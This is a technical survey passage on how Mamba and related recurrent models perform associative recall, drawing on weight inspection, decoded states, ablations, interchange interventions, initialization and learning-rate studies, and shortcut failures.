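The trained blocks also deviate systematically from the identity. Koren and colleagues note patterns more complex than a single diagonal and attribute them to selectivity, meaning that a trained model keeps keys and values in separate subspaces so that stored pairs that are not facts do no harm. The keys and values must be separate in both the D-dimensional embedding and the N-dimensional compressed form.

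When letters are keys and digits are values, separating their compressed forms prevents letter queries from matching any pair that starts with a digit. Letter queries can still match a pair of letters, such as when a query for B comes before a padding token C and the layer stores C under B. The layer then retrieves the embedding of C. Because letter embeddings are orthogonal to digit embeddings, only a letter followed by a digit can change the digits' scores.

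Orthogonality only ensures that key queries don't read the pairs that start with a value. Koren and colleagues describe these pairs as not being written to the state, but that would be strictly true only if F mapped every value to zero.

According to Koren and colleagues, the operators show that trained models learn these orthogonal embeddings. This gives some independent support to the recall formula, whose constant for trained models depends on this separation. It also means that the identity is not quite the right target. MQAR doesn't use digits as queries, and training ignores outputs at non-query positions, so training doesn't directly constrain how digits match one another.

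The separation leaves fewer dimensions for keys and values, which have to divide the D dimensions between them. With D = 64 and N = 16, keys that fill 16 dimensions leave 48 for the values, and the typical overlap between two values rises from 0.125 to 0.144. This increase is small given that the separation removes about half of the noise terms with a single query, but it grows as N approaches D.

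### The attention matrix and the shift

Koren and colleagues also compared the implicit attention matrices of trained linear models with the ideal matrix of the exact circuit. They again compared the patterns by eye, and the trained matrices looked like noisy versions of the ideal one at each combination of D and N.

Koren and colleagues also tested the convolution through its effect on an MQAR sequence, because its weights are mixed up with the projections around them and hard to interpret directly. If the layer copies values, $G_{vv}\xi_\tau$ should resemble the token at τ and no other. If it shifts keys by one step, $G_{kq}$ should match the pair at τ with the token at τ − 1. The first test gave a dominant main diagonal, and the second gave a dominant diagonal one place beside it, as expected from the circuit.

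These results agree, but they aren't independent evidence. In the linear model without decay, every entry of the implicit attention matrix is a sum of four entries of $G_{kq}$, and the shift test computes the same matrix without setting the entries above the diagonal to zero. So if the heat map of $G_{kq}$ is right, the attention matrix and the shifted diagonal must look right too. For A 6 B 3 C 7 B, the ideal shift-test matrix has six nonzero entries on the shifted diagonal, which only reflect that each token comes before the next, and one below the main diagonal, which links the final B to the 3 and is the only one the layer can use.

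The relationship does not hold for the full Mamba block, where a SiLU nonlinearity follows the convolution. No fixed matrix $\hat{E}$ links token pairs to the layer's input, so the two operators are not defined. One can still compute the implicit attention matrix for any given text, but it no longer follows from a single table of token matches. Koren and colleagues ran all the checks described so far on the linear simplification.

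### Decoding the state

The hash-table reading of the circuit makes a prediction about the state, too. The state of a trained model should look like noise, but projecting it back onto the vocabulary should reveal the facts. The projection multiplies the state by one matrix on each side:

$$\text{decoded table} = (E^\top P_{\mathrm{out}})\;h_t\;(S_C\hat{E})$$

Koren and colleagues keep the half of the result that belongs to the current token, which leaves a table with one row per possible answer and one column per possible query.

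The two-dimensional example from the compressed circuit shows what this does. The keys A, B and C and the digits 6, 3 and 7 both have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Counting only the three facts A 6, B 3 and C 7, the part of the state that holds the values is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 1.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

Nobody could guess the facts from these four numbers. Decoding them gives

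| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.36 | 0.48 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 1.64 | 1.60 |
| 7 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 2.00 |

The largest number in each column is on the correct digit. An uncompressed state would have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

Koren and colleagues found the pattern they were looking for in their trained models. Across several values of D and N, the raw states looked random, but the decoded tables resembled the ideal table of facts.

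Each column of the decoded table contains the scores the model would give if that column's token came next as a query, ignoring the small effects of the query step's own write and of the token before it. A model that answers every query correctly must therefore give the correct value the highest score in each stored key's column, whatever circuit it uses. The rest of the table is more informative, because high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the wrong entries are small. In the small example, every answer is right even though several wrong entries are larger than 1.

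Koren and colleagues also use the decoded state to argue against the compressed circuit of Huang and colleagues, which reserves a separate column of the state for each key. If the trained models used that circuit, decoding the values would be enough, because each column would already belong to one key. Instead, every entry of the state was nonzero, and the facts appeared only after decoding both the keys and the values.

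The problem described at the start of this section weakens this argument. In a linear model without decay, training could just as well find the circuit of Huang and colleagues with its columns mixed by some invertible matrix R. The state would then look just as scrambled and would also need decoding on both sides. The size of the state is better evidence, because the trained model with 32 columns for 512 keys had too few columns for this circuit, mixed or not.

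### Removing parts of the block

The ablations are the one check in which Koren and colleagues started from something close to the full Mamba block. They trained a one-layer model on MQAR with V = 128, 64-token sequences and 16 facts, using D = 64 and N = 16. They then removed one component after another and trained a new model each time:

| Model | Convolution window | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba without layer normalization | 4 | 1.00 |
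| Also without decay | 4 | 1.00 |
| Also without the gate | 4 | 1.00 |
| Also without the nonlinearity after the convolution | 4 | 1.00 |
| Same, with a shorter window | 2 | 1.00 |
| Same, with no access to earlier tokens | 1 | 0.06 |

The accuracies are means over five seeds, and the spread between seeds rounds to zero in every row. The final 0.06 is about 1/16, the accuracy of guessing at random among the 16 values in the context. Guessing among all 64 possible values would give less than 0.02.

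Unlike the other checks, these experiments change the model, and they do so before training. They show which components a model needs to learn the task, but not which ones a trained model uses. An interchange intervention on the trained model's activations could show that. For instance, a full Mamba block might do part of the matching in its gate, while a block without a gate might learn to do that part elsewhere. Koren and colleagues conclude only that the gate is probably involved in recall but doesn't limit it.

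The task was also easy for a model of this size. The recall formula predicts a score of about 99% for the linear model at these dimensions, which leaves the other components almost no room to improve it, so we can't tell from the perfect scores how much they can help. They do seem to help when memory is tight, since the full block did better than the linear model in the larger grids.

Decay is one example, since the model in the second row works without it. However, another mechanistic study, *How does Mamba perform associative recall?* (Le Corre, Huang and Bietti, 2025), identified a forgetting behaviour alongside writing and reading. Koren and colleagues summarize it as a study that doesn't address capacity and uses a simplified Mamba on MQAR with a small vocabulary. Writing and reading correspond to the two halves of the recall circuit, but forgetting has no counterpart in the linear circuit,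 which keeps everything it stores. The two findings are compatible because a model can learn to use decay when it is available without depending on it.

The collapse in the last row is the clearest result in the table, but it is specific to Mamba's design, in which only the convolution binds key to value within a layer. *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a post by the developers of Mamba's successor, reports that leaving out the short convolution made small synthetic tasks like MQAR "somewhat harder" to train but did not harm retrieval on more realistic tasks, such as finding a statement hidden in a long text. The developers did not study the mechanism, but they hypothesize that two other changes, a bias on B and C and a new form of the recurrence, serve much the same function as the convolution.

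## Do trained models use the circuit, and where do they bind key to value?

Koren and colleagues examined the trained weights of a linear simplification of Mamba, and their ablations show only what a model needs in order to learn recall. To find out how a full model recalls, one has to change its activations while it runs and see what happens to the answer. Researchers did this in 2025 for attention, Mamba and several other architectures. After looking inside the Mamba layer, they found that Mamba uses induction, with the short convolution as its first step, which reversed their earlier conclusion that it retrieves the answer directly. The convolution mostly carries the key to a different place than in the designed circuit, however.

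### One intervention, step by step

Suppose a two-layer model reads A 6 B 3 C 7 B and correctly answers 3. Changing the stored key from B to D gives A 6 D 3 C 7 B. The query, the final B, no longer matches any stored key, so the model can only guess among the three digits, and the probability of 3 drops to about a third.

An interchange intervention runs the model on this corrupted sequence but replaces one activation with the one from the original run. Here the activation is the vector that the first layer passes to the second at a single position. If the answer returns, that vector must have contained what the corrupted run lacked. Three positions are informative:

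| Restored position | What it means if the answer returns | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Key (2) | The second layer found the key in its original place and did the whole lookup | Direct retrieval in layer 2 |
| Value (3) | The first layer had copied the key to the value, and the second layer matched it there | Induction |
| Query (6) | The first layer had already completed the lookup | Direct retrieval in layer 1 |

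The value position is the most informative. Its token is 3 in both runs, so the two vectors there can differ only in what the first layer brought in from earlier positions. The same is true of the query position, where the token is B in both runs.

The intervention usually recovers only part of the lost probability. Suppose the probability of 3 is 0.9 in the original run, 0.3 in the corrupted run and 0.84 after restoring the value position. The intervention has then recovered 0.54 of the lost 0.6, or 90%. If several positions each recover part of the loss, the model may be using more than one route.

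This is stronger evidence than a heat map that looks right, because the intervention changes the answer. But it replaces a whole vector, so it can't show which part mattered. Intervening between layers also can't reveal anything that a layer creates and uses only internally, which turned out to matter for Mamba.

### Results on associative recall

The researchers trained two-layer models with widths from 16 to 256 on lists of 32 pairs, with 8,192 keys and values. They reported the best run across several learning rates. Attention gave the correct answer a likelihood of 100%, compared with 98.9% for Based and 90.3% for Mamba. DeltaNet also came close, while H3 and Hyena failed.

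*Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* introduces Based, which combines short convolutions with linear attention. In the two-layer version, the first layer is a gated convolution with a three-token window and the second is linear attention.

In attention and Based, restoring the value position recovered the answer, so these models use induction. In Mamba and DeltaNet, the query or key position mattered instead, which suggested that one layer performed the whole recall.

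Results from single-layer models supported this division. Attention failed, as expected, because it needs two layers. Based failed too, but a one-layer Based model consists only of the convolution, so its failure is little evidence about linear attention. At width 256, Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy with one layer and 91.25% with two, so it evidently didn't need the second layer. The two-layer model's lower score probably reflects the difficulty of training rather than a lack of memory. Assuming Mamba's usual state size of 16, Koren and colleagues' formula predicts almost perfect recall of 32 pairs even for a single linear layer of this width.

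Mamba also tends to do the lookup in the earliest possible layer. In models with up to three layers, the researchers restored each layer's direct contribution to the query position. The successful Mamba models relied mainly on the first layer at every depth. Some also used the last layer, but none of the three-layer models used the middle one. Attention and Based relied mainly on the second layer, the earliest layer where induction across layers can finish.

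The researchers accidentally gave every architecture position embeddings, which tell a model where each token is, although only attention was supposed to have them. Removing the embeddings generally improved the recurrent models, but attention's accuracy at width 256 fell from 100% to 5.62%, not far above the 3% expected from guessing among 32 values. Attention's induction starts by copying from the previous position, which is hard to learn without knowing which position that is. A convolution doesn't need the embeddings for this step because it has the order of its last few tokens built in.

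H3's failure is more surprising, because Fu and colleagues built the shift into its design and it had solved recall with a vocabulary of ten tokens. Hyena also contains a short convolution. So a one-token shift may be necessary for these architectures to recall, but it isn't sufficient. The layer also needs a way to match the query against thousands of possible keys.

### Inside the Mamba layer

Results in the first version of the analysis suggested that direct retrieval was only part of the explanation. The researchers had shortened Mamba's convolution from four tokens to three, two and one, and had also removed it. Accuracy jumped when the window grew from one token to two, the shortest window that includes the previous token. Without the convolution, Mamba failed to learn the task. Longer windows also made the first layer more likely to do the retrieval.

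Based also depended on its short convolution. Replacing the convolution with a filter that spans the whole sequence reduced accuracy considerably, although a long filter can represent a one-token shift just as well.

In the first version, the researchers concluded from these results that short convolutions were responsible for association in both architectures, but they still classified Based as using induction and Mamba as using direct retrieval. They listed as a limitation that they could not examine the parts of a Mamba block separately, because its convolution and state-space layer run in optimized code that their intervention tools could not reach.

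The later version adds evidence from inside the layer and changes the conclusion about Mamba. Mamba carries out both steps of induction in a single block. Its convolution moves the key to a later token, and its state-space layer retrieves from that token.

Intervening between layers did not reveal the first step because the block never outputs that step's result directly. The convolution's output at a later token contains the key, and the state-space layer uses this output to write to the state. But the block's output at that position is whatever its read vector retrieves there, which doesn't help the later query. The block passes useful information to the next layer only at the query position, where its output already contains the answer.

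This makes Based and Mamba look much more alike than the labels "induction" and "direct retrieval" suggest. Both bind the key with a short convolution and then match it with a recurrent layer that works like linear attention. In Based, the convolution is a separate layer, so an intervention between layers can detect the binding, whereas in Mamba it shares a block with the state-space layer. The difference reported in the first version was therefore partly due to where the layer boundaries fall in each architecture. The evidence from inside the layer covers only Mamba, so DeltaNet's apparent direct retrieval may or may not have the same explanation.

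The internal analysis also showed that in nine of the ten Mamba checkpoints that worked, the convolution carried the key two steps, to the next key in the list. In the circuit of Koren and colleagues, it moves the key one step, to its value. In the sequence A 6 B 3 C 7, the convolution in those nine checkpoints would move B to the position of C, while the one in the circuit would move it to the position of 3.

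### Which column would hold the answer?

If a model binds a key to its value at the next key, the bright entry in the implicit attention matrix should move. The following account is an inference from where the convolution takes the key, not a measurement of the matrix in a trained model.

With a window of four tokens, the convolution's output at the position of C can contain 6, B, 3 and C, which includes both the key B and its value 3. The state-space layer can store this pair at that step if its write vector comes from B, two tokens back, and the content comes from 3, one token back.

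The exact circuit needs only small changes to work this way. The convolution passes on three separate tokens, $(x_{t-2};\, x_{t-1};\, x_t)$. The write vector takes the first, the read vector takes the last, and the output projection keeps the middle one:

$$y_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} x_{\tau-1}\, \langle x_{\tau-2},\, x_t \rangle$$

In the sequence A 6 B 3 C 7 B, the dot product is 1 only at τ = 4. The layer returns the token at position 3, which is the correct digit, but the weight is in column 4, where the token is C.

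| | Binding at the value | Binding at the next key |
|---|---|---|
| Write vector at τ | $x_{\tau-1}$ | $x_{\tau-2}$ |
| Token returned from τ | $x_\tau$ | $x_{\tau-1}$ |
| Shortest window | 2 | 3 |
| Last row for A 6 B 3 C 7 B | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 |
| Last row for A 6 B 3 C 7 C | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 |

In the second sequence, the queried pair is the last in the list, so the query takes the place of the next key. The layer writes the pair and reads it back in the same step, so the entry falls on the diagonal. A reader would probably mistake this for the query retrieving itself.

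A trained model's row would not be this clean, because Mamba-1 computes its input, write vector and read vector from the same convolution, followed by a nonlinearity. In the circuit by Huang and colleagues, such mixing can put large weights on other columns without changing the answer. Still, the answer would come mainly from the next key's column. A test for whether the largest weight is at the value would wrongly classify such a model as not using a recall circuit. A map labelled with the original tokens would show B attending to C, an unrelated key.

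Setting the entry in column 4 to zero and recomputing the output would test this directly. If the inference is right, the answer should disappear, while zeroing the entry in column 3 should have little effect. One could also extend the matrix back through the convolution, as Zimerman and colleagues did. In the channels that carry the value, the weight should then move back to column 3, because the 3 in the mixture at position 4 came from there.

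This does not conflict with what Koren and colleagues found in trained weights. Their linear models had a window of two tokens, so the convolution at C could reach 3 but not B, and binding at the next key was impossible within one layer. Their operators show that a model with this window learns to bind at the value, but not what a model with the default window of four would learn. The full Mamba models that succeeded with a window of two must have either bound at the value or moved the key in stages over both layers.

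It isn't obvious why trained models tend to bind at the next key rather than at the value. Binding at the value requires the layer to distinguish only two tokens, because the current token can serve as both the query and the stored value. Binding at the next key requires three, which should be a disadvantage in a narrow model. The evidence comes from only ten working checkpoints on one task, so the preference could depend on that task's format, in which a key follows every value at a fixed distance.

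### Associative Treecall: keys and values that are not adjacent

Associative recall always puts a value right after its key, which suits a short convolution. The researchers therefore designed a second task, Associative Treecall (ATR), in which the distance varies. They generate each text from a random grammar, whose rules expand a symbol into a phrase and can nest phrases inside one another. One token at the edge of each phrase is the parent of the others. In the main setup, the parent comes last:

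```
a b M c N
```

Here M is the parent of a and b in the inner phrase. N ends the outer phrase and is the parent of M and c. Each query is one token and the answer is its parent, so the answer for a is M and the answer for M is N. M is two tokens after a, and N is two tokens after M, but b is right next to its parent. With more nesting, other tokens can come between a token and its parent, so no single shift works for every pair.

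The architectures divided broadly as they did on associative recall, with more variation. Attention and Based stored the association at the parent before retrieving it, while most of the others appeared to retrieve directly. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the models that retrieved directly tended to do so in the second layer, but they used a mix of layers when the vocabulary was smaller.

Without its convolutions, Mamba still reached 93.4% on ATR at width 256. It learned two-layer induction, as attention does, in which restoring the answer's position after the first layer brings back the correct output. So the convolution is not strictly necessary for association in Mamba, as the first version had hypothesized. A state-space layer can also carry a key forward to its value. Mamba's failure on ordinary associative recall without convolutions therefore looks like a training failure, since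 the two-layer solution exists there too.

With this form of induction, the evidence would be in two implicit attention matrices. For a query of a in the example, the first layer's matrix should have a large entry in the row for M and the column for a, which moves the key a to its value M. Without a convolution, each column again corresponds to a single token, so the second layer's matrix should have a large entry in the row for the query and the column for M.

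The 93.4% score reflects more than recall, because the grammar makes some answers easier to guess. Each type of phrase favours certain parents, and a model can learn these preferences during training. One-layer attention, which cannot perform induction across layers, reached 74.69% in a setting with 20 different tokens, compared with 96.25% for two layers. The interventions are therefore better evidence of induction than the accuracy is.

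To check for memorisation, the researchers held back 20% of the possible query-answer combinations during training. Attention with a width of 256 scored 95.62% on familiar combinations and 68.12% on new ones. For most architectures, the interventions gave similar results on both, so new combinations did not trigger a different mechanism. The main exception was a convolutional variant of Based, whose induction was much weaker on the new combinations.

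Induction across layers did not consistently generalize better. Mamba did worse than attention but handled some new combinations. H3 beat Mamba on new combinations at three of the five widths, even though H3 did poorly on familiar ones.

### Mamba-3 without the short convolution

The successor architecture drops the short convolution in favour of biases on B and C and a new recurrence. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, derive this recurrence, which also includes the previous step's write. Apart from the rotations that Mamba-3 applies to B and C, the new update is

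$$h_t = a_t\,h_{t-1} + \gamma_t\,(B_t x_t) + \beta_t\,(B_{t-1} x_{t-1})$$

with $\gamma_t = \lambda_t \Delta_t$ and $\beta_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,\Delta_t\, a_t$. The model computes λ, a number between 0 and 1, from the input. At λ = 1, the last term vanishes and the rule is that of Mamba-2.

Lahoti and colleagues describe the last two terms as a two-token convolution that acts on the product of B and x inside the recurrence. Mamba's usual convolution instead acts on x, and often on B and C, before the layer forms that product.

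This difference matters for recall. The earlier convolution lets the layer combine a write vector from the key with content from the value. Mamba-3's recurrence delays a finished write, in which the key's vector is already attached to the key's own content. Unrolling the update shows the consequence. For τ < t, the entry of the implicit attention matrix is

$$\alpha(t,\tau) = (a_t \cdots a_{\tau+2})\,(a_{\tau+1}\gamma_\tau + \beta_{\tau+1})\,(C_t \cdot B_\tau)$$

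In the first layer, every coefficient here depends on the tokens between τ and t, not on the token at τ − 1, and including the rotations would not change this. The weight on a value is therefore the same whatever key came before it, so the first layer cannot find the value by matching its key. This means the new recurrence does not replace the convolution in the one-layer circuit.

It could, however, perform the first step of induction across two layers. Suppose the step size is 1, the decay factor is 0.1 and $C_t \cdot B_\tau$ is always 1. Under Mamba-2's rule, the weights on the current token and the two before it are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. With λ close to 0, they become roughly 0, 0.1 and 0.01, so the layer's output consists mostly of the previous token. The layer could therefore copy each key to its value, and a later layer could do the matching, as in attention.

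The biases would help because the copying should not depend on the tokens. Without a bias, the dot product of C and B varies from one pair of tokens to the next. Adding a constant vector to both C and B adds a constant term to every dot product. The two-layer route described here is an inference from the equations of Lahoti and colleagues.

Their ablation supports the practical claim that language models can do without the convolution:

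| Model with 440 million parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Mamba-3 without the biases or the new recurrence | 16.68 |
| Without the biases | 16.49 |
| Mamba-3 | 15.72 |
| Mamba-3 with a short convolution added | 15.85 |

Adding the convolution back made the model slightly worse. The new recurrence helped little without the biases. The comparison doesn't include a model with the biases and the old recurrence, so we can't tell whether the benefit of each change depends on the other. Perplexity also averages over all tokens, most of which do not require recall.

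Retrieval tests at 1.5 billion parameters are more relevant, and their results were mixed. The standard version of Mamba-3 scored 40.1 on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, compared with 39.1 for Mamba-2. On SWDE, which requires extracting facts from web pages, it scored 28.5 to Mamba-2's 30.7. On one test of finding a statement hidden in 4,096 tokens, twice the training length, it scored 50.6 to Mamba-2's 11.8. Dropping the convolution clearly did not severely impair retrieval, although the two architectures also differ in other ways.

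If Mamba-3 uses the two-layer route, a one-layer version should fail at associative recall where one-layer Mamba succeeds. In a two-layer version, restoring the value position between the layers should recover the correct answer.

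## Why do models fail to learn a recall circuit they could represent?

A model can recall poorly because its state is too small, because its architecture cannot express the circuit, or because training does not find it. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these causes. Proofs can sometimes establish whether the state is large enough and whether the architecture can express the circuit. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, compares what the two kinds of model can compute, but not what gradient descent finds. To show that training is the cause, one has to change how the model trains, keep the architecture and state size fixed, and get a different result.

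### Starting Mamba as linear attention

Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024) conjectured in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* that Mamba's poor copying and recall might be due more to training difficulties than to limited memory. They trained a small Mamba to copy strings of 50 characters, and its accuracy stalled. Its implicit attention matrices, averaged over the channels of each layer, put weight mainly on recent tokens. An eight-layer model with softmax attention as its fourth layer copied perfectly, even at twice the training length, and its attention map reached back to the original string.

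They therefore changed Mamba's starting weights to make its matrix resemble that map:

| Component | Starting value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate a | $-\exp(-c\,a_{\log})$ instead of $-\exp(a_{\log})$, with c = 2, 4 or 8 | Decay factors close to 1 |
| Step size Δ | Input weights near 0, bias 0.54 | Δ ≈ 1 for every token |
| Read weights $W_C$ | Average of their usual random values and the write weights $W_B$ | Similar inputs match |
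| Short convolution | Identity | Each token passes through unmixed |

For example, if $a_{\log} = \ln 4$, the usual rate is −4, and a step size of 1 leaves 2% of the old state after one step. With c = 8, the rate is about −0.000015, and 98% remains after 1,000 steps. Once the decays and step sizes are close to 1, the entry of the matrix reduces to

$$\alpha(t,\tau) \approx C_t \cdot B_\tau = \hat{x}_t^\top W_C^\top W_B\, \hat{x}_\tau$$

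which is linear attention. If $W_C$ and $W_B$ are independent random matrices, their product is noise, so a token matches its own copy no better than any other token. Averaging them makes the product roughly half an identity matrix plus noise, which gives similar inputs a higher score from the start.

These settings supply only the half of the recall circuit that matches keys. In A 6 B 3 C 7 B, a first layer with these weights would match the final B to the earlier B, as in the broken circuit without the shift. The model must still learn to bind each key to its value. The derivation also assumes that earlier layers have already given matching positions similar vectors.

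Trockman and colleagues tested all sixteen combinations of the four changes on the copying task, with ten seeds each. In Mamba-1, only the slower decay had a significant effect, and the identity convolution seemed slightly harmful. In Mamba-2, the slower decay and the correlated read and write weights each helped, and adding the identity convolution brought many runs to 100% accuracy.

With the new initialization, a two-layer Mamba-2 of width 1,024 learned to copy strings of about 4,000 tokens, whereas it struggled to learn 1,000 from the default one. On MQAR, the limit rose from about 900 tokens to 1,800 or more. In a separate copying test, a state size of N = 32 with the new initialization did about as well as N = 512 with the default. Since neither the architecture nor the state size changed in the length tests, the default model's failure at those lengths cannot have come from a lack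 of memory.

Pretraining on text had a similar benefit. A pretrained Mamba with 130 million parameters learned both tasks well after fine-tuning, and a new model that started from the mimetic weights did nearly as well. Some layers of a pretrained model also had slow decay and correlated read and write weights, and these layers' weights made good starting points for new models.

Trockman and colleagues tried only three learning rates (0.001, 0.0005 and 0.0001), which weakens the comparison with default weights. Some of the default models might have succeeded at a rate in between.

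### A narrow window of learning rates

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, examined its effect in more than 3,000 runs. Their MQAR experiments used a vocabulary of 8,192 and four settings, from 64 tokens with 4 pairs to 512 tokens with 64 pairs. They trained attention, Mamba, Hyena and other models with one or two layers and widths from 64 to 2,048. For each combination, they swept the learning rate and reported the best result, averaged over three seeds.

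Two-layer attention solved the task over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena had near-zero accuracy at most rates, then jumped to nearly their best accuracy within a narrow range that the coarser grid of Arora and colleagues could miss. With the finer grid, a two-layer Mamba solved MQAR at sequence lengths far above its width. Hyena also improved, but its accuracy remained well below that of attention at small widths.

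A comparison at a single learning rate, or on a coarse grid of learning rates, can make attention look better merely because it is easier to tune. Mamba's earlier failures under such conditions are therefore weak evidence about what it can represent. The finding that Hyena needs a large width is better supported, because it still held under a finer search.

Okpekpe and Orvieto's results show that tuning can determine whether a recurrent model learns to recall when its state is large enough to do so. They also argue that transformers and state-space models differ mainly in their optimization, not in their expressive power. That is too strong as a general claim, because the lower bound on state size holds however well a recurrent model trains.

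Decay plausibly explains the narrow window. If the coefficients are held fixed, the entry α(t,τ) is also the derivative of the output at t with respect to the input at τ. When the product of the decays is tiny, so is this derivative, and an error at the query hardly changes the parameters that write the answer into the state. The exact circuit can still recall the answer when α(t,τ) is very small, but a model that starts with such small entries gets almost no gradient for learning the circuit.

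This would explain why slower decay helped in both versions of Mamba. It also fits DeltaNet, which has no decay and trained about as reliably as attention. Okpekpe and Orvieto propose vanishing gradients as the main difference but did not isolate their effect, and DeltaNet's larger state may also have helped.

### Wider or deeper

Width and depth also affect the two families differently. Recurrent models improved with width, even with a single layer. One-layer attention failed on MQAR at every width, recalling about one pair per sequence on average, the same as guessing at random among the values in the context. Adding a short convolution on the keys alone raised its accuracy from 2% to 99%, so the plain model's problem was its architecture.

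Copying produced a starker contrast:

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

The 24-layer Mamba failed even though, with the same state size per channel, its states hold about 45% more numbers than the wide model's, so total memory cannot explain these scores. The wide model may have benefited from less noise in each vector, or it may have been easier to train. Either way, matching two architectures by parameter count isn't enough for a fair comparison if one uses its parameters for depth and the other needs width.

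Okpekpe and Orvieto report 98% for a tuned one-layer Mamba without a convolution, which conflicts with the evidence that Mamba needs one. This layer has no obvious way to bind a key to its value. The value could still affect, through the decay, how much of the key's earlier entry is kept, but they did not test whether the model works this way.

*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* repeats the check on small one-layer models with 32 pairs, three learning rates and five seeds. Without a convolution, tuning the learning rate raised Gated DeltaNet from 52% to 87%, but a version of Mamba-2 never exceeded 17%. So the learning rate explains part of the convolution's apparent benefit for Gated DeltaNet, but almost none of it for Mamba-2.

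### Matching only where the pairs used to be

A model can also reach nearly perfect accuracy with a solution that works only on sequences like those in training. You, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba*, moved the key-value pairs of MQAR to new positions. They trained a 130-million-parameter Mamba on each of three layouts and tested it on all three:

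| Trained with pairs | Tested at the start | Tested at the end of the first half | Tested scattered over the first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 99.7% | 15.4% | 22.4% |
| At the end of the first half | 82.6% | 99.4% | 54.1% |
| Scattered over the first half | 90.8% | 78.1% | 81.0% |

The implicit attention matrix helped explain the drop in the first row. A late layer focused on the pairs during ordinary tests, but when the pairs moved, most of its weight stayed at the start of the sequence. You and colleagues call this a positional shortcut. The transformer Pythia still scored about 94% on both new layouts.

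However, the model could not have reached 99.7% using position alone, because the pairings change from one sequence to the next. It must have used the query to choose among the stored values. It appears to have learned a way of matching that works mainly for pairs in the expected place.

Ignoring everything after the initial list may be a sensible use of limited memory, since it keeps the layer from filling its state with useless pairs from the padding. Quadrupling the state size raised accuracy from 81% to 97% when the model trained and tested on scattered pairs, which suggests that memory was part of the difficulty. But a model trained with pairs at the start still scored only 36% when tested with pairs at the end of the first half. Mimetic initialization hardly helped there either (16%), presumably because a good starting point doesn't change which solutions work on the training data.

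The scores may exaggerate the failure, because You et al. count a test case as correct in the 2024 preprint of this work only if the model gets every pair right. A model that answers each of 16 queries correctly with 89% probability would score only about 15% under that rule, if its errors are independent.

In another test, all keys were identical but their values differed. Models trained with pairs at the start mostly returned values from the first quarter of the list, while those trained with later pairs tended to return values from the last quarter. Because the query matched every key equally well, this shows that position influenced which value the models returned, but not that they failed to match content.

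You et al. also describe an "n-gram shortcut", in which the model relies on the format of the pairs or on part of a key. After training on two-token keys, Mamba scored 99.98% on ordinary tests. When they added pairs whose keys shared their second token, its score fell to 66%, while Pythia's stayed at 99.99%. Mamba probably gave too much weight to the shared token. A model trained on one-token values scored zero on two-token values, but this is weaker evidence, because its training included neither that format nor its separators.

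*How Linear Recurrent Models Recall from Context* attributes the failure to the short convolution, which lets the step size depend on only a few nearby tokens. Adding a long convolution that also controls the step size raised accuracy on scattered pairs with four-token keys and eight-token values from below 5% to 80.5%. The improved model still reached only 36% to 42% on the shifted layouts, so the long convolution did not remove the positional shortcut.

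### Why reversed sequences are hard to match

*Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied a different bias of the convolution. In one task, a number comes before two symbols that each stand for a shift. The symbol 3 means "subtract 2" and 4 means "subtract 8". In training, the pair 3 4 subtracts 6 instead of 10, and the pair 4 3 never appears. When tested on 4 3, a model that adds the two shifts subtracts 10, while a model that treats 4 3 the same as 3 4 subtracts 6. Mamba strongly favoured adding the shifts.

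To find out how, Chen and colleagues zeroed the entries of the implicit attention matrix that carry the number and the symbols to later tokens. The answers hardly changed. They then replaced the convolution's outputs at later tokens with those from a sequence containing 4 3, and the model gave the answer for 4 3 on almost all the other pairs. The model had carried the information through its convolutions and barely used the state. This was possible because the sequences had only eight tokens, and each layer's convolution reaches back three tokens.

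The convolution gives each position in its window a different weight, so the pairs 3 4 and 4 3 produce different vectors. When Chen and colleagues set all these weights to 1, the model favoured the symmetric answer. A transformer with an added convolution showed the same bias as Mamba.

The second task requires the model to match sequences through its state. It reads five orderings of the same three numbers, then one of them in reverse, and has to give the position of the original. For example, the query 37 92 28 should match 28 92 37. Filler tokens keep the query out of reach of the convolutions. Mamba scored 100% in training but no better than chance on new sets of numbers, which suggests it had memorised the training sequences. A transformer solved the task.

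In principle, Mamba's convolution could pass the three numbers on in separate channels. The read vector could then hold them in the opposite order from the write vector, and only the reversed sequence would match in all three places. The architecture can therefore express at least the matching step, but training did not produce a version that generalized.

Mamba solved the task once it had position embeddings and a connection that bypassed the convolution. This supports the idea that the convolution's mixing of tokens was the obstacle. But the position embeddings also helped considerably, so the result does not show how much of the failure the convolution alone caused.

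### What a failed run can tell

Whether a single training run succeeds can depend on chance, and it can also depend on the training schedule. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, small two-layer models see four pairs, then distracting tokens, then a query. Several recurrent designs did no better than random guessing (about 2%), even though similar models could recall 32 pairs without the distractors. Boesch and Wee then trained an unchanged architecture with the query close to the pairs at first and gradually moved it away, which raised accuracy from 2.1% to 100%.

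Even so, the outcome varied from seed to seed. Seven of ten runs succeeded with this curriculum, compared with one of ten without it. If the true success rate is 10%, three seeds will all fail 73% of the time, so an experimenter who tried three would probably conclude that the model can't do the task. At 70%, all three would fail less than 3% of the time.

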